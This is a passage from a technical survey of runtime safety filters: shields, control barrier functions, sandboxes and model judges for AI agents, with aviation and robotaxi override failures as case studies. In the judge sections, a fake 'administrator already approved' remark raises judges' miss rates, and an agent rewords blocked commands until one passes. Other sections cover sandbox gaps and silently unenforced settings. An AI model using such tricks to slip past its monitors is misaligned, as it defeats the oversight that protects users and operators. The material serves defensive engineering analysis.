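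A model judge and a sandbox can also work together on a single command. Claude Code has an optional sandbox that blocks network access, and the agent can attach a list of the sites a command needs. The judge reviews the list together with the command. If it approves, the sandbox opens those sites for that command only and keeps blocking all others. For network access, the judge then only has to decide whether the listed sites are acceptable, without foreseeing every connection the command might make.

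### What a sandbox still assumes

A sandbox protects only what lies outside it. An agent allowed to edit a workspace can ruin the work in it, or add a harmful change to a program that someone later runs outside the sandbox. In Codex's cloud version, a setup phase before the agent starts has network access and installs the software the project needs, so the limits on the agent do not cover those downloads.

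An agent can also cause harm through connections that its sandbox permits. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a network policy that lets the company's own agents connect to expected sites, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Such a policy controls where agents send data, but not what data they send. In the GitHub token incident, the agent sent the token to a cluster inside the company, so a sandbox that allowed connections to that cluster would have allowed the upload.

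Tighter limits interfere with work. GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, has a sandbox that can deny access to the folders where programming tools keep their settings. GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings* notes that these folders may hold passwords or access tokens, but that builds may fail if access is denied. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but laborious, since someone has to configure each new capability. People under time pressure tend to loosen such limits. In June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules that approved shell commands in advance, and many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python to run. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

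The guarantee also depends on the operating system. On macOS and Linux, Copilot's sandbox sends network traffic through a local program that checks each destination, and it blocks other connections. On Windows, a program can ignore the setting that routes its traffic this way and connect directly. Administrators can also list the add-on tool servers that Copilot may use by name, by address or by the exact command that starts them. Because users choose the names, GitHub advises against relying on them to establish which server is running.

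All of this works only if the agent's software has loaded the rules. On 25 September 2026, GitHub released a validator for the files in which companies set Copilot's limits. According to *Is Your AI Agent Sandbox Enforced?*, a guide by the consultancy Convective, GitHub said it did so because malformed files and unsupported settings can leave the rules unenforced. An administrator who misplaces a comma could believe that the restrictions in the file apply while the agent runs without them. In one respect this is worse than a wrong rule, because the agent keeps working smoothly and nothing prompts anyone to check.

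A correct settings file can also fail to take effect. GitHub's *Configuring enterprise-managed settings* warns that when a company distributes the file to its computers itself, any machine that does not receive it is not restricted by it. Coverage also varies among the terminal, editor and cloud versions of Copilot. GitHub (2026) describes any version the managed settings do not cover as a gap through which someone could run a command that the company would normally control.

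Software can be designed to fail safely in these situations. Copilot's command-line version stops users from switching off approvals even when the setting that imposes this ban contains a value it does not recognise. For the sandbox, administrators have to turn on fail-safe behaviour themselves. On a computer that does not support the sandbox, the program might not apply a centrally issued requirement to use it unless a second setting makes it stop all work when the sandbox is unavailable.

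A validator can find a malformed file, but it cannot show that a particular computer enforces a well-formed one. Convective recommends testing enforcement by having the agent try to read a forbidden folder, contact a blocked site and use a credential it should not have. Each attempt should fail visibly. The tests should run again after every change, because an update to the agent's software can disable a working rule.

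## How an error in the world model weakens the guarantee

A filter gives no protection if its rules never load, but most errors in a world model are less severe. For example, a tyre may grip slightly less than the engineers assumed, or a distance sensor may read slightly too high. For some kinds of filter, an engineer can calculate in advance how much such an error weakens the guarantee, but for others a single small error removes it entirely.

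### One missing transition in an exact shield

The shield for the hot water tank assumes that at most 2 litres flow in per second, so it lets the agent open the valve at any level up to 93 litres. Suppose the inflow sometimes reaches 3 litres per second. The valve must stay open for three seconds, so the level can rise from 93 to 102 litres, 2 more than the tank holds. With the correct limit on the inflow, the threshold would have been 90 litres.

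The error can be detected after one second, when the level has risen from 93 to 96, which the model rules out. Shutting the valve then would still prevent the overflow, although it would break the rule that limits wear. But a shield built exactly as Alshiekh and colleagues describe allows every action the agent proposes from then on, and their proof no longer covers this tank.

Here an error of 1 litre a second moves the threshold by only 3 litres. Other omissions do far more damage, such as forgetting that the valve can jam open. Once the model includes this fault, opening the valve is never safe because the tank might overflow, and keeping it shut forever is unsafe because the tank might run dry. The winning region is therefore empty, yet the original shield treats most of the game's 602 states as safe.

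Collecting data doesn't fully solve this problem. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues point out in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that samples alone cannot prove a transition impossible. If an engineer watches the open valve for 1,000 seconds and never sees a rise of 3 litres, a standard 95% confidence interval for the chance of such a rise still extends to about 0.37% per second. At that rate, it would happen about once every four and a half minutes of inflow. A common workaround is to assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability, but this is a new assumption about the world.

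An exact shield contains no probabilities, so its proof is the same whether an omitted event is rare or common. An engineer can account for rarity separately. If the events missing from the model have a combined probability of at most ε at each step, the specification holds for h steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^h, because it cannot fail before one of them occurs.

### Small errors in probabilities add up over time

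Probabilistic shields lead to a similar formula. The usual measure of error is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the model gives a robot a 2% chance of slipping and the real chance is 2.1%, the distance is 0.001.

Suppose that for every state and action, the model's distribution over next states is within ε of the true one. Imagine running the model and the real system side by side from the same state, with the same agent's policy. It is always possible to link the two random draws so that both systems move to the same next state with probability at least 1 − ε. The two runs then stay identical for h steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^h, and as long as they are identical, either both have failed or neither has. Their probabilities of failure within h steps therefore differ by at most

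1 − (1 − ε)^h,

which is never more than hε.

Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove this bound for Markov chains. A Markov decision process becomes a Markov chain once the agent's policy is fixed. They also show that no smaller bound holds in general. Their example amounts to a system that never fails according to the model but in reality fails with probability ε at each step, so after h steps the real and modeled probabilities of failure differ by exactly 1 − (1 − ε)^h.

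With ε = 0.001 and h = 100, the bound is about 9.5 percentage points. An action that the shield allowed at a calculated risk of 1% may thus have a true risk of about 10.5%, even if the agent then follows the policy that is safest according to the model. Over 1,000 steps, this true risk may rise to about 64%.

To keep the additional risk over 100 steps below one percentage point, ε must be no more than about 0.0001. Guaranteeing that accuracy for a single probability with 95% confidence takes about 184 million observations under Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error.

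The bound uses the largest error in any state the agent might reach, so a low average error is not enough to support the guarantee. Brorholt and colleagues tracked the average total variation distance between their learned models and the true environments during training. The largest improvement came with the first update, after 1,000 episodes. But a large error in one state hardly changes an average over thousands of states and actions, and that state may be where a safety violation occurs.

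Merging similar states can also hide an error. Bian and Abate examine a weaker definition of closeness that compares only the probabilities of entering certain groups of states. In a row of states, for example, neighbours may differ by at most ε in their chance of failure, even though failure is impossible at one end and certain at the other. A model that treats the row as one group may correctly predict that the system will enter it but be wrong about which end it will enter. Bian and Abate prove that under this definition, the probability of reaching a given state can differ by 1 after two steps, however small ε is.

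In experiments, errors in estimated probabilities have made shields less safe. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues built shields that treated observed frequencies as the true probabilities. They took between 10 and 20,000 samples of each action in each state, in a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pac-Man. With small and moderate samples, the shields frequently missed the required safety level, although the agents often earned high rewards. The measured safety levels are rough because each comes from 15 test episodes in each of three training runs.

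If an action makes a robot slip 10% of the time, there is a 35% chance that ten samples of it contain no slip, and a model built from those samples would lack the transition entirely. The model's errors also don't cancel out, because the shield allows actions whose estimated risk is low and so tends to let through those whose risk the model underestimates.

### How far a drifting robot can overshoot

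For control barrier functions, the loss is a distance. Suppose a robot approaches a line on the floor that it must not cross, and h is its distance from the line, which becomes negative on the far side. The filter limits the robot's speed towards the line to αh. The floor slopes slightly, which the model leaves out, so the robot also drifts towards the line at up to δ metres per second. The true rate of change of h then satisfies

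ḣ ≥ −αh − δ = −α(h + δ/α).

The sum h + δ/α now satisfies the same condition that h satisfies when the model is correct. Its rate of decrease is at most proportional to its size, so the sum never falls below zero and h never falls below −δ/α.

With a drift of 0.2 metres per second and α = 0.5, the robot can end up 0.4 metres past the line. Beyond the line, the filter commands the robot to back away, and at 0.4 metres this motion cancels the drift. If the robot starts 2 metres away and always moves as fast as the filter allows, it crosses the line after about 3.6 seconds and is 0.38 metres past it after 10 seconds. Without the drift, it would be about a centimetre short of the line at that point. A larger α reduces the overshoot, to 0.1 metres for α = 2, but it also lets the robot approach faster.

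The same reasoning applies to filters that issue commands at intervals. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) defines the barrier loss as the amount by which the observed h falls short of the model's prediction after one step. If this loss never exceeds c, then h cannot fall below −c/γ, where γ is the share of the margin that the filter lets the robot use up in one step. At ten commands a second, the drift causes a loss of 0.02 metres per step, so with γ = 0.05 the limit is again 0.4 metres.

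Control theorists call this gradual loss input-to-state safety. Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, define a set as input-to-state safe if the machine stays within a slightly larger set despite disturbances. The enlargement depends on the strongest disturbance and shrinks to zero with it. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, had already shown that under a sufficiently small disturbance the machine stays within such an enlarged set and returns towards it if pushed out. The original set remains safe if the disturbance fades quickly enough as the machine approaches that set from outside. *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (2022) derives the same pattern for an inverted pendulum, where a stronger disturbance moves the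 guaranteed boundary farther out.

### When the overshoot has no limit

The formula −δ/α holds only if δ limits the effect of the error on h everywhere the machine may go, including outside the safe set. Kolathaya and Ames give an example in which it doesn't. Their system follows the equation

ẋ = −x + x²u,

and x must not exceed 2. With u = 0, x simply decays towards zero, so the system is safe and meets the CBF condition. Now suppose a constant disturbance d is added to u. Starting from x = 2, the system stays safe if d is at most 0.5, because the decay is at least as strong as the push. If d is larger, x grows without limit. With d = 1, it becomes infinite after about 0.7 units of time. The disturbance itself is constant, but its effect is x²d, which increases as the system moves farther from safety. Kolathaya and Ames restore a gradual loss with a controller that pushes back harder as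 x grows.

The filter also needs enough control to keep correcting the machine once it has left the safe set. The car in the earlier example is 40 metres from a wall, travelling at 20 metres per second, and can just stop in time by braking at 5 metres per second squared, so its stopping-distance margin h is zero. If a wet road halves the braking, the car needs 80 metres to stop and hits the wall at about 14 metres per second (51 kilometres an hour).

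In this example, the error lowers h by at most 10 metres per second. With α = 0.5, the formula would limit the overshoot to 20 metres, but without the wall the car would go 40 metres too far. Outside the safe set, the CBF condition requires harder braking than the car can manage even in the filter's model, so the filter cannot meet it.

### Errors in the measured distance

Suppose there is no drift, but the robot's sensor overstates its distance from the line by up to e. The filter then allows a speed of α(h + e), which gives

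ḣ ≥ −α(h + e).

By the same argument as before, h cannot fall below −e. If the sensor reads 0.3 metres too long, the robot can end up 0.3 metres past the line. This time changing α doesn't reduce the overshoot, because α affects only how quickly the robot gets there. If the robot also drifts, the two overshoots add up to e + δ/α, or 0.7 metres in this example.

A small measurement error can cause a large error in h. If the speedometer shows 18 metres per second when the car is moving at 20, the filter calculates a stopping distance of 32.4 metres instead of 40 and overestimates the margin by 7.6 metres.

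For more complicated machines, *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) treats a wrong state estimate as an error in the executed control. The filter calculates a control that suits the estimated state but differs from the one the true state requires. With the modified filters the paper studies, the system is still guaranteed to stay in the original safe set if the errors are sufficiently small, but only in an enlarged set if they are larger. Kolathaya and Ames report that in earlier work on ordinary control barrier functions, small sensing errors made vehicles leave narrow lanes, and delays in sensing and control caused flying robots to collide.

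These results require a limit on the measurement error, which is hard to establish when a neural network estimates the state from camera images. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) extends the theory to this case. It assumes that the possible errors are known and that each measurement contains enough information to identify the true state. These assumptions can cover a network that places a pillar 5 centimetres too far away, but not one that misses the pillar altogether, because the filter then has no distance to correct.

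### Why tool calls have no small-error bound

The total-variation bound and the CBF bound both start from a measure of the model's error and rely on small errors having limited effects. Tool calls often have no such measure. Two account numbers that differ by one digit may belong to unrelated people. If a filter takes "Bob" to be the user's son but the payment goes to a colleague of the same name, the wrong person receives the full amount.

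The total-variation bound applies to this case but is useless. The filter's model predicts with certainty that the son will receive the money, when in fact the colleague certainly will. The distance between the predicted and actual distributions is 1, the maximum, so the bound on the additional risk is 1 − (1 − 1)^h = 1, which doesn't rule out any level of risk.

A sandbox limits the damage better than a rule engine in one respect. If its settings wrongly leave one server reachable, its other limits still hold, though they do not protect that server.

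Model judges can also react strongly to a small change in their input. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray added a 16-token remark (a token is a word or part of a word) to 35 unacceptable requests, claiming that an administrator had already approved them. The remark did not change what was being requested, but the miss rates of 8 out of 11 judges rose by 20 to 60 percentage points. The data showed no clear increase for the other three. The test used short instructions instead of complete tool calls, so the effect on a working agent may differ.

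### How misses accumulate

Engineers can still measure how often a judge makes such mistakes, even if they cannot limit the harm from each one. If a judge misses a fraction β of unacceptable calls and its errors are independent, the probability that at least one of H such calls gets through is

1 − (1 − β)^H.

This is the same formula as for probabilistic shields, with the miss rate in place of ε. Anthropic measured a 17% miss rate for Claude Code's judge on overreaching actions. At that rate, the chance that at least one of ten dangerous calls gets through is 84%. The plausible range for the miss rate is 9% to 30%, which puts that chance between 61% and 97%.

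Most calls in an ordinary session are harmless, so the risk accumulates more slowly, but it still accumulates. If 1% of calls are unacceptable, the chance that the filter has let at least one through is about 16% after 100 calls and 82% after 1,000.

Without the assumption of independence, a miss rate of 17% per call is compatible with any chance from 17% to nearly 100% that at least one of ten dangerous calls gets through. The chance is 17% if the agent proposes the same command ten times and the judge always gives the same answer, in which case either all ten calls get through or none do. It could approach 100% if the agent rewords the command after every refusal until it finds a version that the judge accepts. The average is 1.7 misses per ten calls in every case, but the misses may be spread over many sessions or concentrated in a few.

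Ray points out that the formula also leaves out how the agent responds to a block. He describes two systems that have equally accurate judges and behave identically when nothing is blocked. After a block, one stops safely and the other proposes a new violation. A test that records the judge's verdicts without blocking anything cannot distinguish between them.

Ray ran an agent on 389 tasks with and without a filter and compared the outcome of each task. With a strict judge, 34 attacks succeeded only when the filter was off, and 5 succeeded only when it was on. With a more lenient judge, the figures were 29 and 22, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with the filter on as proof that blocking changes what the agent does next.

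### How the losses compare

| Filter | Example of an error | What is still guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact shield | Inflow of 3 litres a second instead of 2 | Nothing after the first event that the model rules out |
| Probabilistic shield | Probabilities off by up to ε | Risk over h steps at most 1 − (1 − ε)^h above the calculated risk |
| CBF with drift | Unmodelled motion of up to δ | h stays at or above −δ/α, if the filter has enough control |
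| CBF with a wrong distance | Sensor reads up to e too long | h stays at or above −e |
| Rule engine | A name refers to the wrong person | Nothing for calls that depend on that name |
| Model judge | Some unacceptable calls look acceptable | At most a limit on how often misses occur |

The bound for probabilistic shields weakens with every step, because each step adds a chance of failure and a failure cannot be undone. The CBF bound stays the same however long the robot runs, because the filter keeps pushing the robot back towards the safe set, so a constant drift leads to a constant overshoot.

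A small overshoot can still be a serious failure. A robot that stops 0.4 metres past a painted line may do no harm, but if the line were a wall, the robot would crash. The CBF bound is useful only if the designer can leave enough space beyond the boundary, which requires an estimate of δ or e.

### Errors in the cautious direction

Engineers can avoid most of these failures by assuming the worst, but this restricts how the system can operate. If they assume an inflow of up to 3 litres a second when it never exceeds 2, the threshold for opening the valve falls from 93 to 90, and the tank loses only a little of its usable capacity. Each additional litre per second lowers the threshold by another 3. If they assume 33 litres a second, no threshold is low enough, and the algorithm finds no safe way to run the tank.

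The same problem affects moving robots. A filter that allows for a drift of 0.2 metres per second when there is none stops the robot 0.4 metres short of every obstacle, again with α = 0.5. A robot 0.6 metres wide then needs a gap of 1.4 metres and cannot get through a 1.2-metre doorway. Trakas and colleagues note that an unnecessarily large margin can leave the filter with no permitted control.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also built shields for learned models that guard against every set of probabilities consistent with the samples. These shields met the required safety level in the tests, but with few samples the agents earned lower rewards than necessary. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, the smallest samples left so much uncertainty that no shield could meet the requirement.

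A cautious shield can also prevent the agent from collecting the data that would correct the shield. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the shield cannot distinguish an action known to be risky from one the agent has hardly tried. It blocks both, so the risk of the second remains unknown. In one of their tasks, an agent had to collect rewards near a gravity well without falling in. With a cautious shield that learned during training, the agent earned an average reward of 8.3 and failed in about 4% of episodes. With a shield based on the true probabilities, it earned 19.9 and failed in 4.5%.

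A cautious shield doesn't always make the agent safer. In one aircraft task, the agent found an imperfect route early. The shield had more data on this route than on others, so it rated the route as relatively safe and later kept the agent on it, even though a safer one may have existed.

A correct model can become wrong in either direction when the environment changes. *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (Pranger, Bloem and colleagues, 2020) studies shields that can overrule the controller of a traffic light. If an accident on a motorway suddenly sends many more cars through nearby streets, a shield whose model still reflects the old traffic may intervene without good reason. This can worsen both the controller's performance and the shield's.

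Judges for tool calls can become too cautious when there are too few examples to test them on. Ray tried to set the thresholds of 23 judges so that they would miss at most 5% of unacceptable requests. With only 35 such requests, half for setting the thresholds and half for testing them, the method made every judge block everything. This sample is too small to certify a 5% miss rate even for a judge that makes no mistakes. With a target of 10%, one judge missed 1% of unacceptable requests but blocked 78% of acceptable ones.

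People may switch such a filter off. A pilot warned of this during the development of Auto GCAS, and by June 2026 a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks off. A stricter filter can therefore give less protection overall. The first stage of Claude Code's judge, used alone, would miss 6.6% of overreaching actions instead of 17%, but it would block far more ordinary calls. Suppose some users would switch off this stricter version but keep the lenient one. If their sessions produce more than about 11% of all overreaching actions, the stricter version lets more overreaching actions through.

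## Aircraft and car overrides that acted on wrong information

A filter with a wrong world model can also replace a harmless action with a dangerous one. Aviation has the best-documented examples, because accident investigators reconstruct such events second by second. The aircraft systems described here overrode human pilots rather than learning agents, and one was not strictly a filter. But each intervened based on a model of the world, and in three of the four cases, errors in that model led to injuries or deaths.

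### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when its nose suddenly dropped. Almost everyone who was not wearing a seat belt hit the ceiling. The nose dropped again, less violently, under three minutes later. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously.

The A330's flight computers protect it against stalling, which happens when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, becomes too large. If the measured angle is too high, the computers lower the nose whatever the pilot commands. Three separate units supply the measurement. According to *In-flight upset, 154 km west of Learmonth, WA, 7 October 2008* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) report on the accident, one unit began sending brief false values two minutes before the first dive. The value that triggered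 the dive was 50.6 degrees, when the true angle was about 2.3. The computers averaged this with a correct reading from another unit, got 26 degrees, and moved the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, 10 degrees nose-down. The captain pulled back on his sidestick immediately, but for about 1.8 seconds this had no effect.

The computers compared the three readings and normally used the average of the first two units. If either differed too much from the median of all three, the computers ignored the new readings and kept using the last good value for 1.2 seconds. They then accepted the next readings without comparing them again. A single false value did no harm, but if another was present when the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers used it. They would have rejected the unit for the rest of the flight if it had stayed wrong for more than a second, but no false value lasted that long.

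Airbus had introduced this procedure to fix a problem found in flight tests, and none of its reviews, simulations or tests revealed the gap. The false values probably came from a labelling error, in which the unit sent the value of another quantity labelled as angle of attack and the computers applied their rule to it.

This was the only such dive in over 28 million flight hours, a rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Certification guidance allowed a rate between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ for failures of this severity, so the aircraft met the standard despite the flaw.

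Airbus first told crews to switch off any unit that showed this fault. When the fault occurred on another A330 that December, the crew switched the unit off within 28 seconds, which removed the danger. Airbus later rewrote the procedure to drop the 1.2-second period and add a check that rejects a unit for the rest of the flight if its readings are inconsistent or oscillate.

### Boeing 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX pushes the nose down at high angles of attack by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the large surface at the tail. Boeing added it because the controls would otherwise have felt lighter in some manoeuvres than regulations allow. MCAS added its own commands, which the pilots then had to counteract. It was not strictly a filter, because it did not check or block the pilots' commands.

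Lion Air Flight 610 crashed shortly after taking off from Jakarta in October 2018, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after leaving Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing 157. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2020) attributes the activation of MCAS to false data from a single angle-of-attack sensor. Each aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. On the Lion Air aircraft, someone had miscalibrated the sensor during an earlier repair, and nobody had noticed.

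The pilots could move the stabiliser back with a switch, but releasing the switch reset MCAS. If the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. Each push moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount regardless of its current position. After several pushes, the pilots could no longer compensate by pulling back on the control column.

The design also relied on a wrong model of how pilots would respond. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, Boeing followed FAA guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air crew took longer. Indonesian investigators concluded that, with MCAS activating repeatedly, the assumptions about the crew's response were incorrect.

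After the first crash, the FAA ordered crews to follow a revised emergency procedure while it worked on a permanent solution. The second crash came four months later. Boeing then changed MCAS itself:

- It compares both sensors and does not act on readings that differ by more than 5.5 degrees.
- It can push the nose down only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high.
- It stops moving the stabiliser while the pilots still have enough control to raise the nose with the column alone.

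A computer with two sensors can detect that they disagree but cannot determine which one is right. Detecting the disagreement is enough for MCAS, because the aircraft can fly without it. Tests by Boeing and the FAA confirmed that the aircraft's basic stall behaviour meets the regulations with or without MCAS.

### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. Fortune (2024) reports that the taxi hit her and stopped, but that its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. The taxi then began to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

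Pulling over after a collision is often sensible, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another collision, but it is safe only if nobody is under the car. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the engineering consultancy Exponent found that the software failed to detect where the pedestrian was, misidentified the part of the car that had hit her and got the car's own position wrong. These errors led the car to continue instead of making an emergency stop.

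So the software chose to pull over when staying put would have been the better fallback. Staying put would have required much less knowledge, though it is not safe everywhere either. A car on a level crossing, for example, has to move. The theorem of Hsu and colleagues requires a fallback that is safe from every state, and in city traffic no simple manoeuvre is.

GM shut down Cruise's robotaxi operations after the accident. Exponent's analysis was part of an investigation by a law firm that Cruise had hired, so it was less independent than the aircraft investigations. Smith (2024) points out that the law firm's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that its report left out GM's internal discussions. Cruise acknowledged the misclassification in its own statement, so it is not in dispute.

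### Why ground collision avoidance suits a filter

Auto GCAS, the F-16 system described in the introduction, takes over more forcefully than either airliner system, yet it has a good record. The US Air Force Research Laboratory, which developed it, reports in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* that it has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The laboratory attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to pilots flying a controllable aircraft into the ground, and estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these, or about 74% of all F-16 deaths.

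Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* lists navigation data, the aircraft's performance and a terrain map as the information the system relies on. This information is easier to get right than the position of a pedestrian after a crash, because mountains don't move and engineers can measure in advance how an F-16 rolls and climbs. The recovery lasts only seconds, so errors in the predicted path have little time to grow.

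The filter also needs very little information about the pilot's intentions. Pilots sometimes dive at the ground deliberately, but they almost never mean to hit it. In its first save, reported by Air Force Magazine, Auto GCAS pulled a pilot out of a steep attack on a ground target a split second before impact. A filter that blocked steep dives in general would have interfered with every such attack. Auto GCAS can allow the dive and still prevent a crash because it intervenes only at the last moment.

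Air Combat Command, the part of the US Air Force that operates its fighters, also reports 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 test flights without a failure. Even if all these trials were independent, the failure rate could be as high as about one in 560, at 95% confidence. Tests on this scale could easily miss a fault as rare as the one on the Qantas flight. The figures for saved pilots do not measure how often the system has intervened needlessly in service.

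### Cross-checks, limited authority and disengagement

The MAX crashes show the danger of relying on one sensor, but the A330 dived even though it had three. Its comparison of them failed when it switched from the stored value back to live data. The ATSB therefore recommends that designers examine how different input values affect a safety-critical function in each of its modes, especially during transitions between them. It also notes that comparing the angle of attack with the aircraft's pitch might have prevented or reduced the dive. Such a check compares different quantities, so it can help when several sensors of the same type are wrong together. Airbus knew that two units with similar errors could outvote the correct one, but considered this extremely improbable.

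Limits on the size of an override reduce the damage when these checks fail. On the A330, two protective functions combined to lower the nose. One could move the elevators by at most 4 degrees at the time and the other by at most 6, so the 10-degree command was about the largest possible. Both functions also had restrictions that kept them from causing such a dive close to the ground. Partly for these reasons, the ATSB considered it very unlikely that the flaw could have destroyed the aircraft. A larger error would have done less harm, because if the computed angle had exceeded 30 degrees, the computers would have switched to a simpler mode without the 4-degree function.

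The original MCAS limited each push of the stabiliser but not the total, a weakness it shared with memoryless shields. Boeing fixed this by limiting both the number of pushes and the stabiliser's final position.

The right limit on an automatic system's authority depends on the task. Auto GCAS must be able to pull up hard because a gentle correction could not save a diving aircraft. Its designers made this acceptable by keeping interventions rare and short and by letting the pilot override them.

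Letting people disengage a system helps only if they can identify the problem in time. The Qantas crew could have prevented the first dive by switching off the air-data part of the faulty unit. But they had only two minutes, and none of the many warnings they received in that time included an instruction to do this. The ATSB concluded that nobody could reasonably have expected them to do it. After the MAX crashes, the FAA required that safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure.

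### The run-time assurance standard

Aviation engineers have turned similar lessons into a standard for filters, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), also known as F3269. Its committee wrote it mainly for drones whose software, such as a machine-learning autopilot, cannot pass traditional certification. The design resembles Simplex switching but adds an input manager, which checks that data are in range and that independent measurements are consistent, given known models of how the system behaves. The input manager must also report the accuracy and delay of the data it passes on.

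The standard defines where a filter may operate. Let R₁, R₂, … be the sets of conditions in which each fallback provably works, and M₁, M₂, … the sets in which each monitor provably detects trouble. The filter's coverage is then

(R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …).

In every condition the system may encounter, at least one monitor and at least one fallback must work. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who worked on the standard, explain in their paper *ASTM F3269* that designers must close any gap with new monitors or fallbacks, or forbid operation in those conditions.

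The formula could count the Cruise case as covered, because an emergency stop would have worked with a person under the car. But the standard also requires the monitor to select a suitable fallback, which the car failed to do.

Nagarajan and colleagues add that the filter's components must meet the level of assurance that the supervised function would otherwise have needed. Designers following the standard must also account for every delay between sensing a problem and completing the recovery, and it recommends that they set an acceptable false-alarm rate. But it leaves the choice of consistency checks to them. The A330 already had such checks, so following the standard would not automatically rule out a similar gap.

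### What carries over to learning agents

ASTM allows the filter to limit the actions of either a human or a program. The errors in the A330 and the MAX lay in the sensor data and the rules for intervening, not in what the pilots did, so a learning agent at the controls would have faced the same nose-down commands.

An AI agent might have coped less well than the Qantas captain. He noticed that his airspeed and altitude displays were fluctuating, compared them with other instruments and stopped relying on them. When the aircraft dived, he responded promptly and without overcorrecting. An agent that received its data only from the faulty unit would have had nothing to compare them with. Its training also might not have included any dives that began against its commands.

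The lesson about repeated interventions also applies to software agents. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after repeated refusals, so a person can correct a judge that keeps making the same mistake. Like the emergency procedure for the 737 MAX, this safeguard works only if someone is there and recognises the problem.

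## Filters that allow for a wrong model or correct it

The A330 dives and the 737 MAX crashes show how much harm an automatic override can do when it acts on wrong information. Designers who expect their model to be imperfect can leave a margin for the error, measure the error while the system runs, or base the filter on several models at once. Each method restores some form of guarantee but requires a new assumption about how wrong the model can be.

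### Margins for a known disturbance

Consider again the robot that approaches a line while a sloping floor pushes it forward at up to 0.2 metres per second. An ordinary CBF filter can let it end up 0.4 metres past the line. If the designer knows a limit δ on the drift, the filter can instead require

ḣ_model ≥ −αh + δ,

where ḣ_model is the rate of change that the model predicts. The true rate is at most δ lower, so it still satisfies the original condition, ḣ ≥ −αh, and the robot never crosses the line.

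With α = 0.5, the filter now allows a commanded speed of 0.8 metres per second, instead of 1, at 2 metres from the line. At 0.4 metres it allows no forward motion, and any closer it commands the robot to back away. If the floor does push the robot forward at 0.2 metres per second, the robot still creeps up to the line. If the floor is level, the filter needlessly keeps the robot out of the last 0.4 metres.

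Derajić gives the general form of this condition, which requires the filter to find a control that satisfies the CBF condition even under the worst disturbance in the designer's set D. When actuators are weak, allowing for D can shrink the safe set itself. At 20 metres per second, the car in the earlier example needs 40 metres to stop on a dry road and 80 on a wet one. A designer who allows for wet roads must therefore treat every state between 40 and 80 metres from the wall as unsafe at that speed, whatever the value of α.

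A stricter condition can leave the filter with no permitted control, so engineers often let the quadratic program violate the condition by an amount ς, called slack, and add a penalty ϱς² to the quantity it minimises. Derajić points out that the guarantee applies only while the slack is zero. With this penalty, the slack is usually slightly positive whenever the filter corrects a proposal, however large the weight ϱ.

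The effect can be small. Suppose the floor is level, the agent always proposes 1.5 metres per second, and the program minimises ½(u − u_p)² + ϱς² with ϱ = 100. The robot then stops about 1.5 centimetres past the line. A designer can easily add this distance to the margin, but the standard proof does not cover the relaxed program that the robot runs.

### Margins for an uncertain state

Sensor errors are harder to allow for, because the filter evaluates every term of its condition at the wrong state. One earlier method, the measurement-robust CBF, adds a margin proportional to a known bound on the error. Nanayakkara and colleagues show that such a function may not exist even when an ordinary CBF does. They propose a robust CBF whose construction requires no bound on the error:

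ḣ ≥ −αh + γ₁y + γ₂y².

Here y is the length of ∇h·g(x), which measures how strongly the controls affect h, and γ₁ and γ₂ are positive numbers that the designer chooses.

The reasoning behind these two terms starts from the control. A wrong state estimate leads the filter to choose a wrong control, and a control error of size d lowers ḣ by at most d·y. If d is no larger than γ₁, the term γ₁y covers the whole loss, and the original safe set stays safe. If d is larger, the uncovered loss is (d − γ₁)y − γ₂y². Whatever the value of y, this is at most (d − γ₁)²/(4γ₂), so h cannot fall below

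−(d − γ₁)²/(4αγ₂).

With α = 0.5, γ₁ = 0.1 and γ₂ = 0.2, a control error of 0.1 does no damage, while an error of 0.3 can lower h to −0.1. The designer needs to know the size of the error only to calculate how much protection the filter provides.

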